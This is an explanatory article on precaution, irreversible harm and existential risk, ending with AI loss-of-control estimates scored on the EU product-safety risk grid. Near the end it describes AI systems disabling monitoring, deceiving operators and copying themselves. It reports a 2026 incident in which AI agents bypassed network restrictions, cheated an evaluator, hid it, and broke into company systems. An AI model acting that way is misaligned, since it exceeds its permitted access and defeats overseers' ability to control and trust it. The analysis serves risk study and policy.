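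Under the two central passages, which the article *Precautionary Principle* quotes, an authority may act without "conclusive scientific evidence" that a risk is real or of how serious its effects would be, but not on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified.

This test concerns the quality of the evidence, not the size of the possible harm. A scenario in which billions of people die is still purely hypothetical if nobody has any evidence for it. Evidence of actual harm is not required, and an experiment that demonstrates one step of a dangerous mechanism could well be enough to justify a proportionate measure. An unknown unknown can never pass the test, because scientists have nothing to verify.

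It is harder to use the precautionary principle to force a reluctant authority to act. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle* examines cases in which challengers argued that EU measures protected people too little. It argues that the court has applied a quantitative threshold to regulatory acts, and that this approach is legally defensible but misses the principle's true nature. If so, the principle is more effective at allowing an authority to act than at requiring it to, and its use against a poorly understood hazard depends on whether the authority is willing to act.

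### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. His example of risk was champagne bottles bursting in the cellar. A producer knows from experience what proportion will burst and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. The success of a new kind of business is uncertain in Knight's sense because there is no group of similar cases from which to calculate a success rate.

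Kaplan and Garrick define probability as a degree of belief, which a person can have about anything, so their definition does not allow for this distinction. But many people do treat the two differently. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether the bet is on red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both preferences, because red and black cannot both be less than 50% likely. Some theorists regard these preferences as a mistake, others as reasonable caution.

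Andy Stirling, a researcher in science policy, also asked how well people understand the possible outcomes. Adding this question gives four states of knowledge.

| State | Probabilities | Outcomes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Well founded | Clear | A hinge with a long test record |
| Uncertainty | Poorly founded | Clear | A new type of battery that might catch fire |
| Ambiguity | Well founded | Disputed | Hiring software that is known to favour certain careers, when people disagree about whether that is unfair |
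| Ignorance | Poorly founded | Partly unknown | CFC gases in early refrigerators, decades before chemists connected them with damage to the ozone layer |

Stirling argues that officials tend to treat risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance all as risk, because risk can be expressed as a number. An assessor who enters an expert's guess into the EU's product safety method is treating uncertainty as risk. Stirling recommends responding to ignorance in other ways, such as monitoring and keeping several options open. The precautionary principle is designed for uncertainty, and the development risk defence for ignorance.

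The line between uncertainty and ignorance depends partly on how hard people have looked for hazards. Nobody in 1930 could have listed the hole in the ozone layer as a hazard. But a chemist could have asked where a very stable gas goes after it leaks, and research on that question might have found the danger sooner.

### When the safety argument is wrong

A calculation can also miss a hazard because the calculation itself contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include this possibility. Let X be the event that a catastrophe occurs, and A the event that the argument for its low probability is sound. A catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound or when it is not, and these cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

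P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that a report gives one in a billion for a fatal accident. A reader thinks that there is a 2% chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that the accident would have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if there were one:

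P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.98 + 0.001 × 0.02 ≈ 0.00002

That is about 2 in 100,000, or 20,000 times the report's figure. On the EU risk grid, the harm's risk level rises from "low" to "high", the same level as the folding chair's fatal fall. The second term accounts for almost all of the result, so the result would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

The correction matters only for very low estimates. With the same assumptions, it raises the estimated probability that the hammer injures a user's eye from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 5,500 and leaves it in the same row of the grid.

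#### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail. If each is 99% reliable given that the earlier parts hold, the argument as a whole has about a 3% chance of containing a flaw. They give historical examples of all three kinds of failure:

- In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, without knowing that radioactive decay heats it. The theory of the time was incomplete.
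- The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.
- NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The evidence on how often errors occur is rougher. One statistical model implies that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. These figures show that a flaw rate of one in a billion is not credible, but they cannot determine the rate for a particular safety report, because many errors are harmless and several teams may have checked an important report.

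The paper's main example comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into a different form of matter. Physicists calculated that the probability of this happening was less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake, over a million times the calculated risk.

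*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same problem for courts assessing the safety of such experiments. In a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge can learn almost nothing about the actual risk from such a figure, because the chance of an error in the reasoning behind it is so much greater.

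#### The missing number

The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The table below varies this probability and holds fixed the report's estimate of one in a billion and the 2% chance of a flaw.

| Probability of the accident if the argument is flawed | Overall probability | Level for a fatal harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 500 | Serious |
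| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 50,000 | High |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500,000 | Medium |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 5 million | Low |

An assessor can therefore get any risk level by choosing the probability of harm if the safety argument is flawed. That probability should be what a reasonable person would have estimated without the argument, since an error in a proof of safety does not show that the product is dangerous. Accident records provide such a figure for a folding chair, but Ord and colleagues admit that there is "very little idea" what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider.

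They reason backwards instead. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the probability of destroying a world of 6.5 billion people would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of similar quality had a serious error, the probability of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it overconfident to assume such a low figure without further argument. Many physicists would presumably reply that a planet-destroying particle is so unlikely that 0.15% is far too high. The formula does not settle this disagreement, but it shows that the two sides need to discuss the probability of disaster given an error.

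It also shows that independent arguments can reduce the risk. If two independent arguments each have a 2% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.04%. If the accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in that case, its overall probability is about 1 in 2.5 million. The safety analysis of the Geneva collider used this approach. Its arguments were that any black holes would evaporate; that any that did not would keep an electric charge, which would make them detectable by their effects on ordinary bodies in space; and that the long lives of certain dense stars rule out a fast-growing kind. But arguments are seldom fully independent, because the same physicists may rely on the same theory in all of them.

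Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that uncertainty could just as well lower an estimate as raise it. They reply that this is true of an estimate near 50%, but that an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. They also apply the method to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion is correct, and a 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million, the estimate would still rise to about one in 10 million.

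### Surviving so far

The absence of past disasters, which people often take as evidence of safety, is weaker evidence when a disaster would have left no observers. The strangelet analysis treated the survival of the Earth, the Moon and the stars as evidence of safety, because cosmic rays have produced similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if such collisions destroyed most planets, every observer would live on one that had survived. Ord and colleagues report that Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect with a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

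A 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom named this selection effect the "anthropic shadow". *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had already illustrated it with a toy model and defined an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" for the resulting error. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe strikes 500 of 1,000 similar planets, and intelligent life later exists on 50 of those 500 and on all of the other 500. Then 50 of the 550 planets with observers have traces of the catastrophe, so observers who compared their records would estimate its probability at 9%, when it is really 50%. If intelligent life never existed on a planet after the catastrophe, observers would find no traces of it, whatever its probability.

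The objection to the anthropic shadow argument is that survival is still evidence. A prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, all of whom miss, should suspect that they missed on purpose. It would be odd to dismiss the question of why they missed just because he had to survive to ask it. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas likewise argues that the shadow does not bias estimates from the historical record.

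The disagreement is about how people should treat their own existence. Suppose a planet's chance of being struck by the catastrophe is 50% under one theory and 10% under another, one struck planet in ten still develops observers, and we find no traces of a strike on our own planet. If we count our existence as part of the evidence, the probability that we would exist and find no traces is 50% under the first theory and 90% under the second, so the clean record favours the second theory by a factor of 1.8. If we take our existence for granted, we consider only planets with observers. The proportion of these with clean records is 91% under the first theory and 99% under the second, so the record favours the second theory by a factor of only 1.09.

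Both approaches have problems. If we take our existence for granted, we have to accept the odd conclusion about the firing squad. But if we count our existence as evidence, it also seems to favour any theory on which the universe contains more observers, which many philosophers find absurd.

The dispute over the anthropic shadow makes little difference for new technologies, because their record is short. Even if there were no shadow, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only annual probabilities above about 26%, with 95% confidence. The shadow also affects only disasters that leave few or no observers. People survive small accidents and near misses and can report them, so these events are better evidence about a new technology than the absence of a catastrophe so far.

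### Acting on unknown unknowns

Engineers regularly protect against dangers they cannot identify. For example, they may design a bridge to carry two or three times its heaviest expected load. Airliners carry reserve fuel, which helps if the runway is closed, the wind is stronger than forecast, or something happens that nobody considered. The EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models also calls for a safety margin.

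Safety margins work because many different causes lead to the same few failures. A bridge designer may not foresee a particular kind of corrosion, but can still allow for the weakening it would cause. A margin gives no protection against an entirely new type of failure. Making early refrigerators twice as strong, for example, would not have prevented damage to the ozone layer. Monitoring and gradual introduction protect against more kinds of unforeseen hazard, provided that the harm appears slowly enough for someone to react.

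Critics object that unknown dangers can justify anything. If unknown dangers are a reason to make a bridge three times as strong as necessary, they might equally be a reason to make it 30 times as strong, or not to build it. Not building it also has unknown dangers, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses this kind of argument against strong forms of precaution.

Ord and colleagues discuss this objection with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it will not destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. By the same reasoning, they stop cancelling once there is some reason to expect more trouble on one side, such as a plausible mechanism or a history of unpleasant surprises from similar products.

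*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and argues that an enormous possible harm lowers the probability needed to justify attention. It replies to the objection that this would prohibit almost anything by arguing that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This reply avoids the comparison with fanaticism, which depends on minute probabilities, but it makes the conclusion depend on the experts who supply the estimates. The paper accepts that these estimates are imprecise and contested, but argues that decision-makers have nothing better and that doing nothing is also a choice. The reply also concerns a danger that people have already described, so it does not help with unknown unknowns.

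Past surprises can at least provide a rough probability for unforeseen hazards. Suppose that six of 400 new household chemicals turned out to have a serious unforeseen hazard. A regulator could then start with a 1.5% probability that the next one will too. If such a hazard typically costs society €1 billion, the expected loss is €15 million per chemical. These figures would justify spending up to €7.5 million on extra monitoring that prevents half of that loss, but not a ban that costs €100 million.

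This calculation limits what unknown dangers can justify, but it needs a group of comparable products. The first product of its kind has no such group, so the result depends largely on what it is compared with. An AI model could be classed as ordinary software, as a new industrial technology or as something without precedent. If losses are heavy-tailed, rare surprises may also account for most of the expected loss, and the six known cases may not include any of that kind.

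## Irreversible harm

Monitoring a new product helps only if somebody can still act on the results. A manufacturer can replace a bad hinge and a doctor can set a broken wrist, but nobody can bring back an extinct species. Product safety law distinguishes reversible from irreversible harm, mostly for harm to one person or one protected interest. Economists and philosophers apply the same distinction to decisions that could permanently harm a whole society.

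### Irreversibility in the legal texts

The European Commission's severity scale grades an injury by how fully the victim can recover, so it largely measures reversibility. But it applies to one victim at a time and has no level for a disaster from which a whole town could not recover. The version for other kinds of harm has the same limit, since its top level covers both the poisoning of one lake and the loss of every lake in Europe.

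The scale is also based on the assumption that hospitals and specialists will be available. This is reasonable for one broken hip, but 100,000 in a week would overwhelm most countries' hospitals, and many injuries that normally heal would become permanent. The severity of an injury can therefore depend on how many others happen at the same time, which someone assessing one chair and one user has no reason to consider.

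In the AI Act, irreversibility appears in the definition of a "serious incident", which the provider of a high-risk system must report to the authorities. According to the European Union's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, this is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
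- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Only the disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible. A three-day blackout that engineers fully repair would not meet that test, although the incident would still count if somebody died.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published for consultation in September 2025, interprets "irreversible" loosely enough to include damage that people can undo slowly and at great expense. A disruption may qualify if it contaminates water, soil or air, destroys patient records that nobody can reconstruct, or disables a power substation that would take years to replace. A provider has two days to report such a disruption, compared with 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. If it is still unclear after two days whether the damage is irreversible, the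 provider should send an initial report anyway.

Providers must also consider such damage in advance, but mainly for its effects on people. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228 covers damage to property, the environment and critical infrastructure where it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Withdrawal and recall

If a dangerous product is already on sale, the law's main remedies are to withdraw it from the supply chain and recall it from buyers. To prepare for this, the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), requires manufacturers to mark their products with a type, batch or serial number, or another identifier.

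A manufacturer that has reason to believe its product is dangerous must immediately correct the problem, warn consumers and inform the authorities. It must also tell the authorities how many items are still in circulation in each country, if it knows. Businesses must contact every affected customer they can identify and publish a notice for those they cannot identify. The notice may not play down the danger with words such as "voluntary" or "in rare situations", or by mentioning that nobody has reported an accident. Customers can normally choose between at least two of three remedies (repair, replacement and refund), and do not pay for shipping.

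Recalls work well for goods that fail one at a time. Suppose a company sells 100,000 of the folding chairs described earlier, and the hinges fail on one in 100. That makes 1,000 failures, about two of them fatal. If the failures are spread evenly over ten years, 100 happen in the first year. The company then recalls the chairs and gets 60% of them back, which prevents 540 of the remaining 900 failures, more than half of the original 1,000, and on average about one of the two deaths. But if the first failure did all the harm, even a perfect recall after it would prevent none.

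AI systems can be easier to recall than physical products such as chairs. The AI Act's definition of a recall includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can do this for every customer within minutes, as long as the provider still controls the system.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. A provider that publishes the weights can later delete the download page, which amounts to a withdrawal, but it cannot delete other people's copies. Those copies have no serial numbers, and their owners can copy them again. In 2023, for example, somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Meta could ask websites to remove the files but could not get back those that people had already downloaded.

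The Act defines a recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" the return or disabling of a system, so trying to recall published weights would presumably count as a recall even if it achieved almost nothing. Publishing weights may cause no harm, and the permanence has advantages, since users can keep a model whose provider goes bankrupt. But if researchers find a serious danger a year later, the provider can't undo the release.

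### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that being able to change a decision later has a value of its own, even to a decision-maker who does not mind taking risks. Economists call this option value. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) retells their example of a redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve or open to loggers. If they preserve it, they can still allow logging later, but if loggers cut it down, the authorities cannot choose preservation once they learn what the forest was worth.

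Suppose a product earns 10 in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 150. If the company delays the release by one period, it learns whether the product is safe.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | | 0 |
| Release now; the harm is permanent | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 | 5 |
| Wait one period, then release only if safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
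| Release now; the company can stop the harm after one period at a total cost of 20 | 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 | 17 |

An analyst who ignored the possibility of learning would recommend an immediate release. Releasing now is worth 5, never releasing is worth 0, and releasing in the second period without having learned anything is worth 10 − 15 = −5. With learning, waiting is worth 9, so it is the better choice. The French economist Claude Henry, who reached a similar result independently in 1974, showed that replacing uncertain benefits with their averages makes people too willing to make irreversible decisions.

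But if the company can stop the harm, it should release immediately, because an immediate release is then worth 17. Waiting has an expected value of 9, so the ability to reverse the decision is worth 8 in this example. The same reasoning favours offering a new AI model from the provider's own servers first and publishing its weights, if at all, after a period of use.

Fisher later gave three conditions for option value: people are uncertain about costs and benefits, they expect to learn more with time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. The value of waiting therefore depends on how much the company can learn. If its test never rejects a safe product but misses some dangerous ones, waiting is better than an immediate release only if the test catches more than about 71% of the dangerous products. With a test that catches half, waiting is worth 2. Some dangers, like those of the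 early airbags, appear only in ordinary use, so a company learns little about them by keeping the product in the laboratory. A small release that it can reverse may then be better than either waiting or a full release.

### Sunstein's two principles

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned this reasoning into a rule for regulators. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, when regulators face an irreversible harm and do not know how large or likely it is, they should spend money, accept a delay or adopt a safety measure to keep the "option" of preventing it later. Under a separate Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible.

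The first principle is narrower than the precautionary principle in EU law, which does not require the harm to be irreversible. The 1992 Rio Declaration, however, refers to "serious or irreversible damage", and American federal agencies must discuss the irreversible commitments of resources that a proposed project would involve.

According to Sunstein, environmentalists use "irreversible" to mean large changes for the worse that people cannot undo, or can undo only with great difficulty, within a relevant period. This definition answers an objection he raises himself, that almost everything is irreversible. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but no reason for special precautions. Even harms that meet the narrower definition differ in how much it costs to reverse them.

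The release example shows that the principle does not need a sharp boundary between reversible and irreversible harm. If reversing the harm costs *c*, an immediate release is worth 19 − 0.1*c*, compared with 9 for waiting. The company should release at once if *c* is below 100 and wait if it is above 100. It should therefore wait if reversing the harm would cost 120, just as it should if the harm could not be reversed at all.

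The other objection is that caution can also cause irreversible losses. A country that closes its coal plants to slow climate change cannot recover the money it spent on them, and if it builds nuclear plants instead, it may create new irreversible dangers. Some economists have concluded that uncertainty and irreversibility are reasons to invest less in cutting emissions. The American judge Richard Posner concluded the opposite. Greenhouse gases accumulate, so their concentration can keep rising even while emissions fall, and he argued that modest cuts now preserve the option of stopping the warming more cheaply later. Sunstein accepts that both sides involve irreversible losses and thinks the only answer is to compare them. For climate change, he concludes that the likely damage justifies the investment.

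The release example already includes one cost of delay, the 10 that the company fails to earn in the first period. If the product earned more than 14 in that period, releasing it immediately would be better despite the 10% chance of disaster. The same might well be true of a medical AI system that saves lives from its first day, because deaths during a delay are also irreversible.

Sunstein describes a second way of understanding irreversibility, from environmental ethics. People who mourn the extinction of a tiger species mean that it was unique and that no sum of money is equivalent to it, not just that replacing it would be expensive. This view doesn't determine how much a regulator should spend on protecting tigers, but it does show a limit of product law's remedies, since repair, replacement and refund work only when someone can undo or compensate for the loss.

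### Ruin

Gamblers speak of ruin when a player loses everything and has to leave the game. Even a small risk of ruin becomes large if people take it often enough. If a society has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year, the probability that it does so within a century is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

The probability of ruin over 1,000 years is about 63%, and if the yearly risk never falls, ruin is eventually certain. If the yearly risk falls by 2% each year, the total probability over all future time is about 5%. In the long run, therefore, whether the risk is falling matters more than its present level.

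Averages are misleading when harm is irreversible. Imagine an investor who stakes everything once a year on a bet with a 99% chance of a 20% profit and a 1% chance of losing it all. The investor's expected wealth grows by 18.8% a year, and after a century it is about 30 million times the starting sum. But an investor who loses once has nothing left to bet, so later profits can't make up the loss, and there is a 63% chance of this happening within the century. The average comes entirely from the other 37% of cases.

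A thousand investors could make such bets safely if the bets were independent and the investors shared the gains and losses. A single investor could also stake only part of the money. A manufacturer of folding chairs is in much the same position as the group, because the income from the chairs that hold can pay for the few that break. Humanity has no comparable protection against a danger that affects everyone at once.

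The total risk of ruin has to stay low, but an activity that adds to it can still be acceptable, since refusing the activity may be riskier. For example, a technology that adds 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk but removes 0.1 points by preventing pandemics makes survival more likely.

### Existential catastrophe as a separate class

Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that existential catastrophes form a separate class. They include extinction and a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow.

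Bostrom argues, in part, that precautions against an existential catastrophe have to work the first time because nobody could learn from one afterward, whereas engineers were able to learn from airbag injuries. Precautions against some smaller disasters also have to work the first time, but those disasters leave survivors who can do better.

The other part is the size of the loss. Bostrom cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people would say the opposite. His reason was that about 80 million survivors could eventually rebuild civilisation, whereas extinction would also remove everyone who might have lived later. If a billion people could live on Earth at any time for the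 next billion years, each for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

Bostrom proposes, as a rule of thumb, maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, though he accepts that other things matter too. The calculation behind this rule has the same form as those criticised as fanatical. It also depends on counting people who do not yet exist. Someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today would still think extinction terrible, but only about 1% worse than the war that kills 99%. They would have little reason to put extinction in a separate class, apart from the argument about learning.

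The same disagreement determines how much delay is worth accepting to reduce risk. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years, because the future lasts for billions of years. For someone who counts only people now alive, one percentage point is worth 80 million lives. If a new technology could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, this person would accept a delay of only about 16 months for the same reduction in risk.

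## Putting a loss-of-control estimate through the product safety method

A well-known estimate of existential risk from AI uses a method that a market surveillance authority would recognise. The method divides the path to disaster into steps, gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities together, as the Commission's guidelines do for the broken hammer. An assessor can therefore enter the result in the EU's risk grid.

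### What loss of control means

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as a scenario where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It concentrates on the active form, in which AI systems undermine control themselves, for instance by disabling monitoring, deceiving their operators or copying themselves to other computers. In the passive form, people give control away by delegating important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the systems (*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, 2026). For example, a bank might let software approve small loans, then large ones, then set lending policy, until nobody on its staff could do the job without it.

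Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for active loss of control: the system has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them against human control, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never be capable enough or that monitoring would catch them in time.

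Many definitions of loss of control don't specify how much damage has to occur. Even a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails has technically escaped control, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, therefore proposed three bands in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025).

| Band | Damage | Recovery |
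|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, but no consequences at national level | Comparatively easy |
| Bounded loss of control | Severe | Difficult but possible |
| Strict loss of control | As severe as harm can be | Impossible |

The EU's severity scale puts bounded and strict loss of control together in level 4.

An incident between May and July 2026 would presumably count as a deviation. AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, says that no human directed the individual steps.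 In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, said that the three conditions had now occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory. The panel gives no probability for a severe loss of control.

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. The panel and its critics disagree about which step in the harm scenario deserves attention. The panel worries most about the agents' goals, and its critics about the company that gave the agents the opportunity. Both steps had to occur, so an assessor would need a probability for each.

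### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the probability of the most extreme case. The paper considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how power would help carry them out. Power helps with most goals, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to seek it. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier ones are true.

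| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
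| 5. This permanently disempowers practically all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it subjective and highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Some of his original figures are also out of date. After the incident of 2026, it is hard to doubt that companies can and want to build AI agents that plan and break into computers. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping the other four figures gives about 10%.

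The estimate covers only part of what researchers call loss of control. It leaves out the gradual handover of decisions to AI, as well as disasters in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

### The estimate on the grid

The European Commission's method allows at most five steps, so an assessor would have to combine some of the six premises. Premises 1 to 3 correspond roughly to the defect, premise 4 to the accident, and premises 5 and 6 to the harm:

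0.208 × 0.65 × 0.38 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of its own, with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%.

The severity is level 4, at which the grid rates a risk as serious if its probability is above 1 in 10,000. A probability of 5% is 500 times that threshold. The risk would be serious even at severity 2, the level of a broken wrist.

The risk is still rated serious after large changes to the inputs. Carlsmith's estimate ranged from about 1% with optimistic figures for the premises to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and that whole range counts as serious. A sceptic could halve all six probabilities and still get about 1 in 1,250. To reach the threshold of 1 in 10,000, the sceptic would have to divide each of them by about 2.8.

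The period matters more, because the grid covers a product's foreseeable lifetime, whereas Carlsmith's estimate covers 49 years. Spread evenly over that time, 5% is about 0.1% a year, still ten times the threshold. The calculation also treats AI as a single product, although the estimate covers all the systems anyone might build.

### Surveys and forecasts

Other people have estimated the probability without a chain of premises. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%.

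The outcome in the second question is a special case of the outcome in the first, so it cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have affected the result as much as the researchers' knowledge did. About 15% of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

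The Forecasting Research Institute collected its estimates more carefully. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on various dangers spent months making predictions and trying to persuade each other. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups.

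| Who | Event | Median | Times the threshold for a serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 38 |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% | 300 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% | 500 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% | 1,000 |

All of these are serious risks on the grid. Only the superforecasters' figure is low enough that the risk level depends on the period used. Spread over 78 years, it is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which would be a high risk for a product that lasts one year and a serious risk for one that lasts three.

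These surveys predate the AI agents of 2026, and the more recent figures come mostly from individuals. People in the industry call such a figure their "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains the term as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* says the phrase could include people misusing AI as well as loss of control. In 2026, Manx Radio reported that a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but was worried about the superintelligence they might help build.

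An assessor cannot simply average such figures, because they refer to different events. Gasiola and colleagues found the same difficulty with probabilities under the AI Act. The phrase "things go badly" is especially vague.

Still, an authority that took any of these numbers at face value would rate the risk as serious, the highest rating. The grid cannot show that the harm is larger than one person's death, but at these probabilities one death would already be enough for that rating.

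### Multiplying many steps

A chain of probabilities is only as reliable as the figures in it. Carlsmith discusses several predictable ways that long chains go wrong.

One is that people fail to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose that six steps all depend on whether AI systems turn out to be hard to control, and that this is a coin toss. If they are hard to control, each step has a probability of 90%, and if not, 10%. Considered alone, each step has a probability of 50%, and an assessor who multiplied six of these would get 1.6%. The true figure is

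0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

The assessor is wrong to use 50% for every step. Once the first step has happened, AI systems are probably hard to control, so the second step has a probability of 82%, the third 89%, and so on.

The number of steps can also affect the result. If an assessor is reluctant to go above 90% and assigns that figure to each of ten near-certain steps, the combined probability is only 35%. Splitting each step in two lowers it to 12%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, named this error the "multiple stage fallacy". The European Commission's limit of five steps gives some protection, since five steps at 90% still give a combined probability of 59%.

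A chain of premises also covers only one route to harm. Carlsmith gives examples of power-seeking that could occur even if one of the premises were false. For instance, a company might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points to his estimate for such cases. Under the EU method, only the route with the highest risk level would count.

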